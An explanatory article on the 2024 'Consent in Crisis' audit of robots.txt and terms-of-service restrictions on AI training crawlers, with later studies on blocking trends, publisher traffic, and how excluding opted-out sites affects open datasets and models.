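# "Consent in Crisis": the 2024 audit of website restrictions on AI training data, and what followed

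## What did the audit measure, and how?

In July 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, published *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), an audit of about 14,000 websites whose text had gone into three open datasets for training AI language models. It found that in the year to April 2024, websites newly barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in the three datasets and about a quarter of the text from the largest sites. *Consent in Crisis* calls the openly crawlable web, as a shared source of training data, the "AI data commons". Most of its evidence comes from robots.txt, a thirty-year-old type of file that wasn't designed with AI in mind.

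### Crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI developers use them to gather training text. Each crawler sends a name, called its user agent, with its requests.

In 1994, crawlers overwhelmed the website of webmaster Martijn Koster, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Koster proposed that website owners use a text file named robots.txt, at the root of the site, to list the pages that crawlers should not visit. Most crawler developers agreed to the idea on a mailing list that June. The agreed text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), includes the warning that it is "not enforced by anybody".

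The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, did not issue an official standard for robots.txt until another 28 years had passed, in September 2022 (Rijo, *Explaining robots.txt*, 2026). Compliance stayed voluntary. In the standard, *RFC 9309*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues describe rules "that crawlers are requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization". A website owner who needs to be certain of keeping crawlers out has to use a password or another form of access control.

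A complete robots.txt file can be as short as this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name two crawlers. In the third, the site's owner asks both to fetch nothing, since the slash stands for the whole site; a longer path, such as /archive/, would cover only that part of the site. Every other crawler may read everything, because the file has no rules for it. An owner can address all unnamed crawlers by writing an asterisk in place of a name, but a crawler named in the file follows only the rules under its name. A site with no robots.txt is open to all crawlers by default. To refuse one crawler and admit the rest, an owner has to know its name.

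Until 2023, websites had little they could name in robots.txt to refuse AI training. OpenAI published the details of GPTBot, its crawler for collecting training data, on 7 August of that year, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT New Web Crawler* (2023). Google followed on 28 September with Google-Extended. *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023) presented it as a way for publishers to choose whether their sites help improve Bard, the chatbot since renamed Gemini, and Google's AI services for developers. Google-Extended is only a name in robots.txt, and Google fetches the pages with its existing crawlers. Refusing Google-Extended does not affect a site's place in Google's search results.

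CCBot is an older crawler run by Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of the web for research and analysis. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists the two lines a site owner can add to robots.txt to block CCBot. Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl's archive, so blocking CCBot also keeps a site's new pages from AI developers who don't crawl the site themselves, and from academics who use the archive.

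### Three datasets from one archive

C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma all come from Common Crawl, which releases a new snapshot of the web about once a month. Each dataset uses a different set of snapshots, automatically filtered to remove duplicates, low-quality pages and personal details such as addresses.

| Dataset | Dates of the crawls | Websites | Share of its websites found in all three datasets |
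|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | 15.9 million | 64% |
| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | 33.2 million | 31% |
| Dolma | May 2020 to June 2023 | 45.2 million | 22% |

The last of these crawls took place in June 2023, two months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so site owners could not yet refuse GPTBot by name when Common Crawl gathered the text. They could already refuse Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, and a site that always did so would not have entered the archive or the audit. "Consent in Crisis" therefore starts with sites that Common Crawl had been able to collect at least once, and tracks what their owners did next.

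### Samples, snapshots and labels

Tens of millions of sites were too many to inspect, so the authors drew two samples. For the head sample, they ranked the sites in each dataset by how much text they supply, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). They then merged the top 2,000 sites from each dataset. Many sites appeared on more than one list, so the 6,000 entries covered about 3,950 sites. For the random sample, they drew 10,000 sites from the 10.1 million present in all three datasets.

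"Consent in Crisis" acknowledges that, because of that second choice, the random sample may lean towards popular or better-quality sites. The sample represents nearly two thirds of C4's sites but fewer than a quarter of Dolma's. Percentages for a whole dataset depend heavily on it, because they combine the observed head sample with an estimate, from the random sample, for everything else. The resulting 95% margins are about two percentage points either way for robots.txt but 15 to 30 points for terms of service, so whole-dataset figures about terms are much less reliable.

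To find out what site owners had wanted in the past, the authors turned to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. For every month from January 2016 to April 2024 they looked up each site's homepage, its terms of service and its robots.txt, which makes up to 100 snapshots per site. They then rated each robots.txt, separately for each crawler they were tracking, on a scale of seven steps:

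1. The site has no robots.txt.
2. The file restricts nothing.
3. The file holds only a sitemap, a list of the site's pages that helps crawlers find them.
4. The file adds a crawl delay, a request to fetch pages more slowly.
5. The file closes search pages and similar addresses.
6. The file closes particular directories.
7. The file closes the whole site to that crawler.

Only the seventh step counts towards the headline figures. A newspaper that closed every article but left its front page open would stay at step six.

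Software can read a robots.txt file, but people had to judge whether a site was a newspaper or a shop, and whether it had a paywall. The authors and 14 paid annotators in six countries labelled the whole head sample and 2,000 sites of the random sample. They recorded each site's purpose, its advertisements and paywalls, and whether it carried images, video or audio. The annotators also found the links to each site's terms. They earned roughly $25 to $30 an hour and $6,972 in total for 14,228 rows of data, so they spent about a minute on each row. That is fast for a task whose instructions ask for a thorough look through many pages, though the team reviewed the work after every 100 to 200 annotations.

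Terms of service are harder again, because lawyers write them in ordinary prose and no two are alike. Here Longpre and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They gave it each document and asked about competing services, about the type of licence, and about crawling and AI. On crawling and AI it had five answers to choose from:

- the terms forbid both;
- they forbid crawling and do not mention AI;
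- they forbid AI but not crawling;
- they restrict either one only under certain conditions or on parts of the site;
- they restrict neither.

The model also had to quote the clauses behind its answer.

To check GPT-4o, the authors classified 100 pages by hand for each question. On crawling and AI, the model scored 0.89 against their answers. The true figure is probably lower, because the authors had improved their prompts by studying the model's mistakes on those same 100 pages, and they report no test on new ones. All the pages came from the random sample, where about 16% of sites have restrictive terms. The check has no separate score for the top 2,000 sites, where the proportion is about half. The score also weights each category by its size, so it would fall only slightly if the model did badly on a rare answer, such as a ban on AI alone.

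### Restricted tokens

The audit's central quantity is the share of "restricted tokens". The authors tracked the crawlers of five AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta) and two non-profit archives (Common Crawl and the Internet Archive). If a site's robots.txt reaches step seven for at least one of these seven organisations, all of that site's tokens count as restricted:

restricted share = tokens from sites that fully block at least one tracked organisation ÷ all tokens

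In an invented dataset of 100 tokens, site A supplies 60 and blocks only GPTBot, site B supplies 30 and blocks no crawlers, and site C supplies 10 and blocks only CCBot. The audit's measure would combine A and C and give 70%. That is more than any single crawler would lose by obeying the rules, since GPTBot would lose access to 60% of the text and CCBot to 10%.

The measure therefore shows how much text comes from sites whose owners block at least one organisation on the list. It is always at least as high as the highest figure for a single organisation, and adding organisations to the list can raise it but not lower it. If owners always blocked the same crawlers together, the combined figure would equal each of the single ones. The gap grows as owners block more selectively. For anyone who builds open datasets from Common Crawl, the relevant figure is the share of text from sites that block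 CCBot. Because the list includes archives, a site that blocks only the Internet Archive counts as restricted even if its owner has never considered AI.

For terms of service, "Consent in Crisis" uses the same phrase to mean the share of tokens from sites whose terms rule out crawling or AI use. The percentages for terms and for robots.txt therefore measure different things.

### Refusal, silence and consent

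The audit combines the token counts of old datasets with the robots.txt files of 2024 to estimate how much of the same material a developer who obeys robots.txt could no longer collect. The estimate assumes that each site would supply as much text as it did before, and it doesn't measure whether crawlers comply. The restricted text is still in the old datasets. C4, for example, still contains the pages that Common Crawl fetched in April 2019, and anyone who has a copy can train on it.

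The historical record is also incomplete, because the Wayback Machine does not have every file for every month. "Consent in Crisis" leaves out sites that could not be retrieved and calculates each share from the sites that existed at the time. As a result, some of the curves are jagged, especially those for terms of service. According to the paper, its early counts of sites without a robots.txt or terms may also be slightly too high for the same reason.

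It is harder to tell whether any of these signals gives or withholds consent. Some refusals are easy to interpret. OpenAI states that disallowing GPTBot signals that a site's content should not be used to train its models. Refusing Google-Extended is almost certainly an objection to how the content is used, since Google still fetches the pages for search. Blocking CCBot is more ambiguous, because the owner may object to AI or may only want to reduce the load on the server. What a crawler's name covers can also change after an owner has listed it in robots.txt. The audit tracked a second OpenAI name, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone using ChatGPT asks a question. At the time, OpenAI treated a refusal of either name as a refusal of both. In December 2025, the company removed the wording that said ChatGPT-User followed robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT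 crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

A robots.txt file that doesn't mention AI is much harder to interpret than one that refuses AI crawlers. An owner whose file had no line about AI in 2022 may have been content, unaware, or without the name of a crawler to list. Longpre and colleagues do not claim that this silence was consent. The "decline" they describe is certainly a fall in the amount of text that a rule-abiding crawler may fetch, but the data cannot show whether owners withdrew a permission they had once given or found a way, for the first time, to express an objection they already had.

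A site's operator writes its robots.txt, but often doesn't hold the copyright to what the site publishes. On a forum or social network, users write the posts, and the file may not reflect whether they want them used for training. Operators have their own reasons for refusing, such as wanting to sell the data. "Consent in Crisis" suggests that some of these reasons may not outweigh people's right to collect public web material for study or non-commercial purposes. It also mentions the argument that machines, like people, have a right to read and learn from the open web. It doesn't take a side, and it leaves open the legal and ethical questions of which signals should bind AI developers and how to enforce them. According to the paper, robots.txt is not legally enforceable, while terms of service are a legal agreement that most crawlers ignore in practice, and the two often contradict each other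 on the same site.

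## How fast did the restrictions grow, and has the growth continued?

In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the seven organisations in the audit. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%, depending on the dataset. In the head sample, which covers the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% within a year. Longpre and colleagues found that the increase came directly after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended. Most of the newly blocked text came from sites that already used robots.txt to block crawlers from some directories or search pages.

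### One rise, several percentages

For the largest sites in 2024, *Consent in Crisis* gives both "28%+", which covers only C4's largest sites, and "25%+", a rounded figure for the largest sites of all three datasets. Both are shares of text, but readers can easily mistake such figures for shares of websites. 404 Media made this mistake in *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, which reported that about 5% of the 14,000 audited websites had blocked AI crawlers.

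The paper does also count websites, and there the gap between large and ordinary sites is wide:

| Share of sites with... | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 2,000 | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a restrictive robots.txt | 38.4% | 35.0% | 26.5% | 3.4% |
| restrictive terms of service | 64.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| news or periodicals | 45.6% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| a paywall | 31.8% | 31.3% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
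| advertisements | 54.6% | 61.4% | 53.2% | 5.4% |

The sites that supply the most text are mostly businesses that earn money from what they publish. The random sample is mostly websites of organisations and individuals, few of which carry advertisements or charge readers.

The largest sites supply only a small part of each dataset. If blocks covered 28% of the text from C4's largest sites and none elsewhere, those sites would have to supply about 18% of C4 for the blocked total to reach 5%. Some smaller sites block crawlers too, so the largest sites' real share is probably lower. Most of the text comes from millions of sites where blocking was still rare in 2024.

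### OpenAI first, and news sites most of all

By April 2024, the owners of C4's largest sites had closed 25.9% of the text on those sites to OpenAI. The figure was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI uses, 4.9% for Cohere, 4.1% for Meta and 3.2% for the Internet Archive. Owners had closed only 1.0% to Google's search crawler, so only a few of them objected to crawling itself.

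OpenAI's figure alone is almost as high as the combined "28%+", while Common Crawl's is about half that combined figure. Anyone building an open dataset from Common Crawl's archive would therefore have lost about half as much of this text as the headline figure suggests.

News sites changed the most. In the head sample, the restricted share of their text rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. Forums and social media also contributed to the increase. Longpre told 404 Media that some site owners were protecting their markets and livelihoods, while others wanted to sell their data.

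### Terms of service

The audit's figures for terms of service are much higher. About 45% of C4's text comes from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use. The detailed estimate is 43.2%, give or take 15.2 points. The estimates are 52.3% for Dolma, with a similar margin, and 52.8% for RefinedWeb, give or take 30.3 points.

In the year to April 2024, the share of text under restrictive terms of service grew by between a quarter and a half, while the share under full robots.txt blocks grew several times over. Most of these terms forbid automated crawling in general, and terms that specifically rule out generative AI began to spread only in 2024. The general bans cover crawlers that collect training data, but they make the 45% figure a poor measure of how many site owners object to AI.

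### The forecast for April 2025

Longpre and colleagues also forecast how the restrictions would grow over the next year. They used SARIMA, a statistical method that predicts a series from its recent values, recent forecasting errors and regularly repeating patterns. They expected full robots.txt blocks to cover another 2 to 4 percentage points of all text and another 7 to 11 points of the head sample by April 2025. They expected terms-of-service restrictions to cover another 6 to 10 points of all text by then. Their robots.txt forecast was already for slower growth than in the year before.

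This forecast has weak support because the surge occupies less than a year at the end of a series of 100 monthly values. The surge also followed an unusual event, the arrival of GPTBot and Google-Extended. It might have continued as more owners heard about the new names, or stopped once those who cared had added them to robots.txt. SARIMA can't distinguish between these possibilities because it uses only the past values of the series. The automatic procedure that chose the model's settings also selected a six-month cycle, which robots.txt files have no obvious reason to follow. One of the two seasonal terms is statistically indistinguishable from zero for all three datasets.

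### A surge, then slower growth

The best evidence on popular sites up to late 2024 comes from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. They followed 40,455 sites that were among the 100,000 most popular every month from October 2022 to October 2024 and had a robots.txt file throughout. They counted a site as restricting AI crawlers if its file named at least one of 24 such crawlers and barred it from the whole site. They did not count rules addressed to all crawlers.

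Blocking surged in late 2023 and then grew slowly. By the end of the study period, 12% to 14% of the 2,551 most popular sites blocked an AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of the rest. Blocking rose again, by a smaller amount, after August 2024, around the time the EU's AI Act came into force, but the timing is the only evidence that the two are connected. Among the most popular sites, the share levelled off and fell slightly in the last months. Liu and colleagues point out that this departs from the steady increase the audit predicted.

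Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the sites removed their rules against GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith and Stack Exchange. More than ten sites owned by Future, a magazine publisher, dropped the rule in May 2024, although its chief executive said in August that the company had no partnership with OpenAI. By the end of the period, 79 sites had gone further and explicitly allowed GPTBot.

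Liu and colleagues also estimated that the audit team's own software misread about one in ten robots.txt files. The audit team has since corrected it. Errors on that scale could have shifted the 2024 levels, but they are very unlikely to explain a rise from under 3% to 20% or more.

News sites continued for longer. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, took 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable and looked up their archived robots.txt files. The share that fully blocked at least one of 63 AI crawlers was 23% in September 2023, 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. It rose 27 points in the first four months and about 10 in the next sixteen. The shares for individual crawlers developed quite differently:

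| Fully blocked crawler | Sept 2023 | Jan 2024 | May 2024 | Sept 2024 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 16.3% | 45.1% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| CCBot | 4.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% | 42.9% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| Google-Extended | – | 31.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% | 43.5% | 43.7% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | – | – | 6.5% | 17.2% | 38.0% | 42.2% |

*A dash means that the name was not among the ten most often blocked at that date.*

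Blocks on GPTBot stopped growing in May 2024, while blocks on ClaudeBot rose more than sixfold in the following year. Much of the later growth probably came from site owners who had already blocked OpenAI and were adding other crawlers. By 2025 the average robots.txt file listed 15.5 AI crawlers. The audit's combined measure would miss most of these additions, although each new block on CCBot still matters for open datasets.

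Judging by these figures, the forecast rise of 7 to 11 points across the head sample looks a little too high. In May 2024, 52.8% of the reliable news sites already blocked GPTBot, so the share blocking at least one crawler can't have grown by more than about 7 points over the next year. News sites make up half of the head sample and restrict more than most other sites. The comparison is rough because these figures are shares of sites, while the forecast is for a share of text.

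The forecast was more accurate for whole datasets. It implied a total loss of roughly 7% to 11% by April 2025, and a count for January 2025, which the next section covers, put the loss at about 8% for FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 in the same dataset came from pages that CCBot was barred from by August 2025. However, the study sampled only the million most visited sites, where blocking is more common, and counted blocks on single pages as well as on whole sites, so the difference between 8% and 20% is not evidence of a new surge in 2025.

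### Why small sites rarely block

The rate among ordinary sites may be low because some owners don't know how to restrict AI crawlers or aren't able to, while others may not mind AI training. Liu and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation among artists. Nearly all of the 203 artists they surveyed wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who had heard of it and had a personal website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

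The researchers then checked 1,182 artists' websites. More than three quarters were on one of eight hosting services, and of these, only the paid version of Wix lets customers edit robots.txt directly. Squarespace offers a setting that refuses AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists there had switched on. Carbonmade refuses two AI crawlers for all its customers. So on many small sites, robots.txt reflects the host's default rather than a decision by the artist.

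The respondents were probably more hostile to AI than artists in general. The team recruited them through artists' own networks, and most of those who had taken precautions used Glaze, a tool against AI imitation that some of its members helped create. The obstacles the respondents described are still real, and the check of hosting services doesn't depend on who answered the survey.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

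Many newer counts come from companies with an interest in the subject. Thunderbit sells web-scraping tools, as does Zyte, which published *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). *What is CCBot?* comes from Known Agents, which sells robots.txt management. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who studied start-ups in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, run a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers. They declare this conflict of interest, and they fixed their method before collecting the data. *AI preferences and opt-out signals* comes from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

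| Count | Sample | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, Aug–Sept 2025 | the million most visited sites | full block on GPTBot | 10.6% (top thousand: 25.2%) |
| Thunderbit, 2026 (vendor) | 7,248 of the top 10,000 sites | block on any AI crawler | 20.3% (news: 47%) |
| Zyte, 2026 (vendor) | 11,100 landing pages | a "Disallow" rule that names an AI crawler | 12.7% (newspapers: 64%) |
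| Known Agents, Oct 2026 (vendor) | top 1,000 sites | any rule for CCBot | 25% |
| IPTC, 2026 | about 500 publishers | site closed to the crawler | CCBot 41.3%, GPTBot 38.1% |
| Mehri and colleagues, Oct 2026 (vendor) | 569 start-ups | AI training crawler barred from at least one of six common pages | 3.2% |

The closest thing to a comparison over time comes from two separate studies. Liu and colleagues found that 12% to 14% of the most popular sites had a rule written specifically against AI crawlers in October 2024. Thunderbit found such a rule on 17.0% of the top 10,000 sites in its 2026 sample. This suggests continued but modest growth, if the two definitions are as similar as they appear.

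Other comparisons are misleading. According to PPC Land, 35.7% of the top 1,000 sites blocked GPTBot in August 2024, up from 5% a year earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the top thousand did in 2025. The lower figure doesn't show that a third of the owners stopped blocking it, because "top thousand" lists vary a lot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a list based on data from Google's Chrome browser, and a fifth of the sites on it are pornographic.

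Zyte also overstates the amount of blocking when it says in a headline that nearly four in ten sites "effectively block AI crawlers". It reached that figure by adding the 12.7% of sites that name an AI crawler to the 27.2% that supposedly block all bots, but the same study found a rule closing the entire site to everyone on only 1.4% of sites. Most of the 27.2% have probably closed only certain directories, as site owners have done since the 1990s.

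News sites still block AI crawlers far more often than sites in other sectors, but the rate depends on which publishers are in the sample. About half of the publishers in IPTC's broad group block no AI crawlers. Among the biggest British and American news sites, 75% block CCBot and 62% block GPTBot, according to a study by the marketing-software company BuzzStream, reported by Search Engine Journal. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that only 9.1% of misinformation sites with a robots.txt block at least one AI crawler.

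Ordinary business sites seem to have changed little. Among the start-ups, 82% mention no AI crawler and 3.2% block one for training. That is close to the 3.4% in the audit's random sample, although the two groups are very different. Young companies want people to find them, and most of what they publish is marketing and documentation.

Since then, some website owners have loosened their restrictions and others have tightened them. *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026), an analysis by another vendor, TechnologyChecker, found that rules explicitly allowing GPTBot tripled in the year to September 2026. Southern's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* reported in June 2026 that Reuters and Time now refuse all AI crawlers except those they have approved.

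All these counts increasingly miss restrictions, because some sites turn crawlers away without saying so in robots.txt. HasData, a web-scraping company, requested pages from publishers' sites, identifying itself either as an ordinary Chrome browser or as GPTBot. The sites served the pages 83.8% of the time to Chrome and 54.2% of the time to GPTBot. In the same test, 115 sites refused GPTBot although their robots.txt allowed it.

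### Does blocking cost publishers traffic?

Site owners might block less if blocking lost them readers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) tested whether it did, using 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which blocked AI crawlers at some point. Because the sites began blocking at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each site's traffic with the change at sites that had not yet blocked or never did. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that traffic in the two groups would have followed the same trend without blocking.

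In the six weeks after blocking, weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to the comparison sites. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and it ranged from a loss of about 1% to a loss of about 13%. Another source tracks browsing by real people, so its estimated loss of about 6% can't simply reflect the absence of bots, but its interval included zero.

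In Zhao and Berman's checks, falling traffic did not predict which sites would block, and the effect disappeared when they assigned the blocking dates at random. Of the 24 sites, 19 had changed nothing else in their robots.txt at the time. The evidence is still thin because only six sites never blocked, which left few to compare with the late blockers. The estimate has also shrunk. PPC Land reported that the paper's first version put the loss at 23% of monthly visits, and at 14% among real people. The 7% figure comes from the April 2026 revision.

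The cause is uncertain too. Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mention a newspaper less often once it blocks them, so fewer people go directly to its site. But blocking a training crawler can't remove anything from existing models. An effect like this within six weeks would more plausibly come from blocking crawlers that fetch pages for live answers, and the study treats blocks on all AI crawlers the same.

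After about 20 weeks, the estimated loss was no longer statistically significant. In a wider set of 500 news sites, the researchers found no loss for those ranked below the top 100. Their main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results, so it provides little evidence of how much publishers lose by blocking now.

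## What do the restrictions cost open datasets and the models trained on them?

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues predicted that if developers respected the restrictions, training data would become scarcer, older and less varied. News sites and forums restrict the most, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt collects a smaller share of recent text and a larger share of text from company sites and online shops. They expected the restrictions to hurt academics and archives as well as AI companies, because many site owners don't or can't distinguish between uses. Some owners had given up listing AI crawlers one by one and closed their sites to every crawler. Others had blocked Common Crawl or the Internet Archive to stop AI companies from getting their text there.

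The measured harm to models is small so far. The most direct experiment found almost no difference in general knowledge and a modest loss in medical knowledge, although it used small models. The harm to archives is easier to see, since hundreds of news sites now restrict the Internet Archive.

### Why blocking CCBot hits open projects hardest

A large AI company that can't get a site's pages from Common Crawl can send its own crawler or pay for access. In 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of other AI companies. University groups and non-profits can rarely afford licences or crawl billions of pages themselves, so most of them get no new text from a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. About one in ten of the million most visited sites blocked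 it in 2025. This also affects research outside AI. According to Longpre and colleagues, more than 10,000 research articles in various fields reportedly cite Common Crawl.

Open Future, a European think tank, pointed out in July 2024 that EU copyright law has an exception for research that neither contracts nor technical measures can override. It therefore expected a milder effect on European researchers than "Consent in Crisis" warned of. The exception makes copying lawful, but it doesn't add the missing pages to Common Crawl's archive, so researchers who need them still have to fetch them themselves.

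Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it crawls a site, so a later refusal doesn't remove the pages it already holds. A dataset built from the whole archive therefore loses recent text first, and loses older text only if its builders remove the pages of sites that have since opted out.

### Training with and without the opted-out sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what they call the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained the same way but only on data from sites that have not opted out.

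The researchers, most of them at the Swiss university EPFL, took the educational web pages in FineWeb-Edu and filtered out those that robots.txt files from January 2025 closed to at least one of 11 AI crawlers or to crawlers in general. This removed 8% of the tokens. The mix of topics hardly changed, though news articles and pages on science and technology became a little rarer and personal blogs a little more common.

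Some of the opted-out text also survived as copies on other sites. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page, and afterwards 0.267% did. Fan and colleagues inspected the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles.

They then trained three models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and each on 100 billion tokens. The first used all the data and the second only the compliant data. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, to simulate a world in which the whole news industry opts out. That took away roughly another 4% of the tokens. All three models took ten standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language:

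| Training data | Average of ten tests | Winogrande alone | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

*The 42.6 is the published average, but the third model's ten scores actually average 42.75, the same as the second model's.*

The compliant model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, where a model chooses which of two things a sentence refers to. The model trained on all the data scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On the other nine tests, the compliant model trails by 0.3 points, but the third model, trained on even less text, catches up again. Removing more text is very unlikely to repair a loss, so differences of this size are probably noise. The amount of noise is hard to estimate because the comparison has only one model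 for each dataset. Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a gap. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five possible answers would score 20%, all three models scored between 20% and 21%.

The missing newspapers had no visible effect even on questions about political claims or about facts that had changed over time. Fan and colleagues think republished articles and other sources made up for their absence.

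The compliant model did worse on more specialised knowledge. On Pinocchio, a benchmark of factual claims, it scored noticeably lower on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims altered to mislead it. The researchers suspect that many such tables are on scientific and medical sites that have opted out, and that training on newspaper articles helps a model identify false claims.

For medicine, the researchers used a method that needed less compute. They continued training a nearly finished compliant model with or without text from nine opted-out medical sites, including WebMD and BioMed Central. In a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, the medical text raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the PubMedQA score was slightly lower with the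 medical text and the Pinocchio score only slightly higher, so the evidence for a medical gap comes from the longer run. Adding back news sites or maths and science sites made no consistent difference.

Fan and colleagues also gave the models the openings of 12,800 New York Times articles to see how much of the rest they would reproduce. The compliant model's longest exact match with the original was on average about 8% shorter than that of the model trained on everything. It answered 27.5% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the other model. The researchers count this as a loss of knowledge, but a difference of 14 questions could easily be chance, and guessing would score 25%.

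### What the experiment leaves untested

Each of the three models was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the 4.5 trillion that remained after the removal. The experiment shows whether the remaining text is worse, but it can't test the prediction of scarcity, because a shortage would affect developers who need nearly all the good text available.

Small models also retain fewer rare facts than large ones, so a large model might learn more from a specialist site and lose more when that site opts out. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the gap changes with model size. They also couldn't test mathematical reasoning properly, because models this small are bad at it with or without the opted-out sites.

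The experiment's opt-outs date from January 2025, and more sites have refused AI crawlers since. Fan and colleagues suspect that many smaller publishers make up for the knowledge lost from major ones, but they simulated a wider withdrawal only for news. A similar withdrawal by medical publishers could hurt performance more. The experiment also provides little evidence about knowledge of recent events, because the training pages and test questions both predate the cut-off. A model trained on little news published since 2023 would probably do worst on questions about later events.

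### Apertus and openly licensed text

Developers have since applied the same kind of removal to the training data of much larger models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two Swiss language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Several people who worked on the compliance experiment also worked on Apertus.

The team ranked websites by how much text they supply and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. They fetched each site's robots.txt in January 2025. If the file blocked any AI crawler on the same list, they deleted the blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. They kept a site's pages if they couldn't retrieve its robots.txt, so some opted-out text may remain.

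The English data shrank by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and the data in other languages shrank by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion. Most of the non-English loss was in European languages with plenty of text online, so languages with little text online lost less.

This rule is stricter than the one Common Crawl follows. By the team's counts, sites that refused CCBot supplied about 65% of the removed English text and 52% of the removed text in other languages. The rest came from sites that had refused other AI crawlers but not CCBot, so an open project that honours only refusals of CCBot would keep much of the text that Apertus removed.

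Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus outperforms other fully open models of its size on multilingual tests. Developers can evidently build a large and useful model while respecting opt-outs, even when they apply them retroactively. The team did not train a second Apertus on the full data, so we don't know how much better it would have been with the missing text.

A more demanding approach is to use only text with an open licence, which explicitly permits reuse. A site that hasn't refused AI crawlers has given no such permission. The Apertus team required open licences for program code, some of which came from the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed material, but not for ordinary web pages. Their search for Swiss material suggests that requiring open licences for all text would exclude a lot of it. Of the many sources they found, only four met their standards for availability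 and licensing: court decisions, parliamentary proceedings, texts in Romansh and the Swiss part of an existing web dataset. They used none of the four for the main training, to keep the model neutral.

### Does blocking favour misinformation or a political side?

A dataset can get worse without shrinking if it loses reliable sites but keeps unreliable ones. Two studies from October 2025 looked for signs of this. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt far more often than misinformation sites do. Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference, since 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites they could check placed no limits on AI crawlers.

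However, the difference is smaller when servers block crawlers directly. When the researchers requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. Under an older name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites may therefore be less open than their robots.txt files suggest. The study didn't examine training data, so it shows which sites crawlers can access, but not what models learn from them.

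Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared blocking by political leaning. Among 3,668 rated news outlets, 58.0% of those classed as neutral blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. This would tilt the remaining news to the right. They also classified about 15,000 websites of all kinds by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. On this measure, the two sides blocked GPTBot at almost the same rate, 7.3% for sites with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% for those with a strongly Republican one, compared with 18.5% for sites with a mixed audience.

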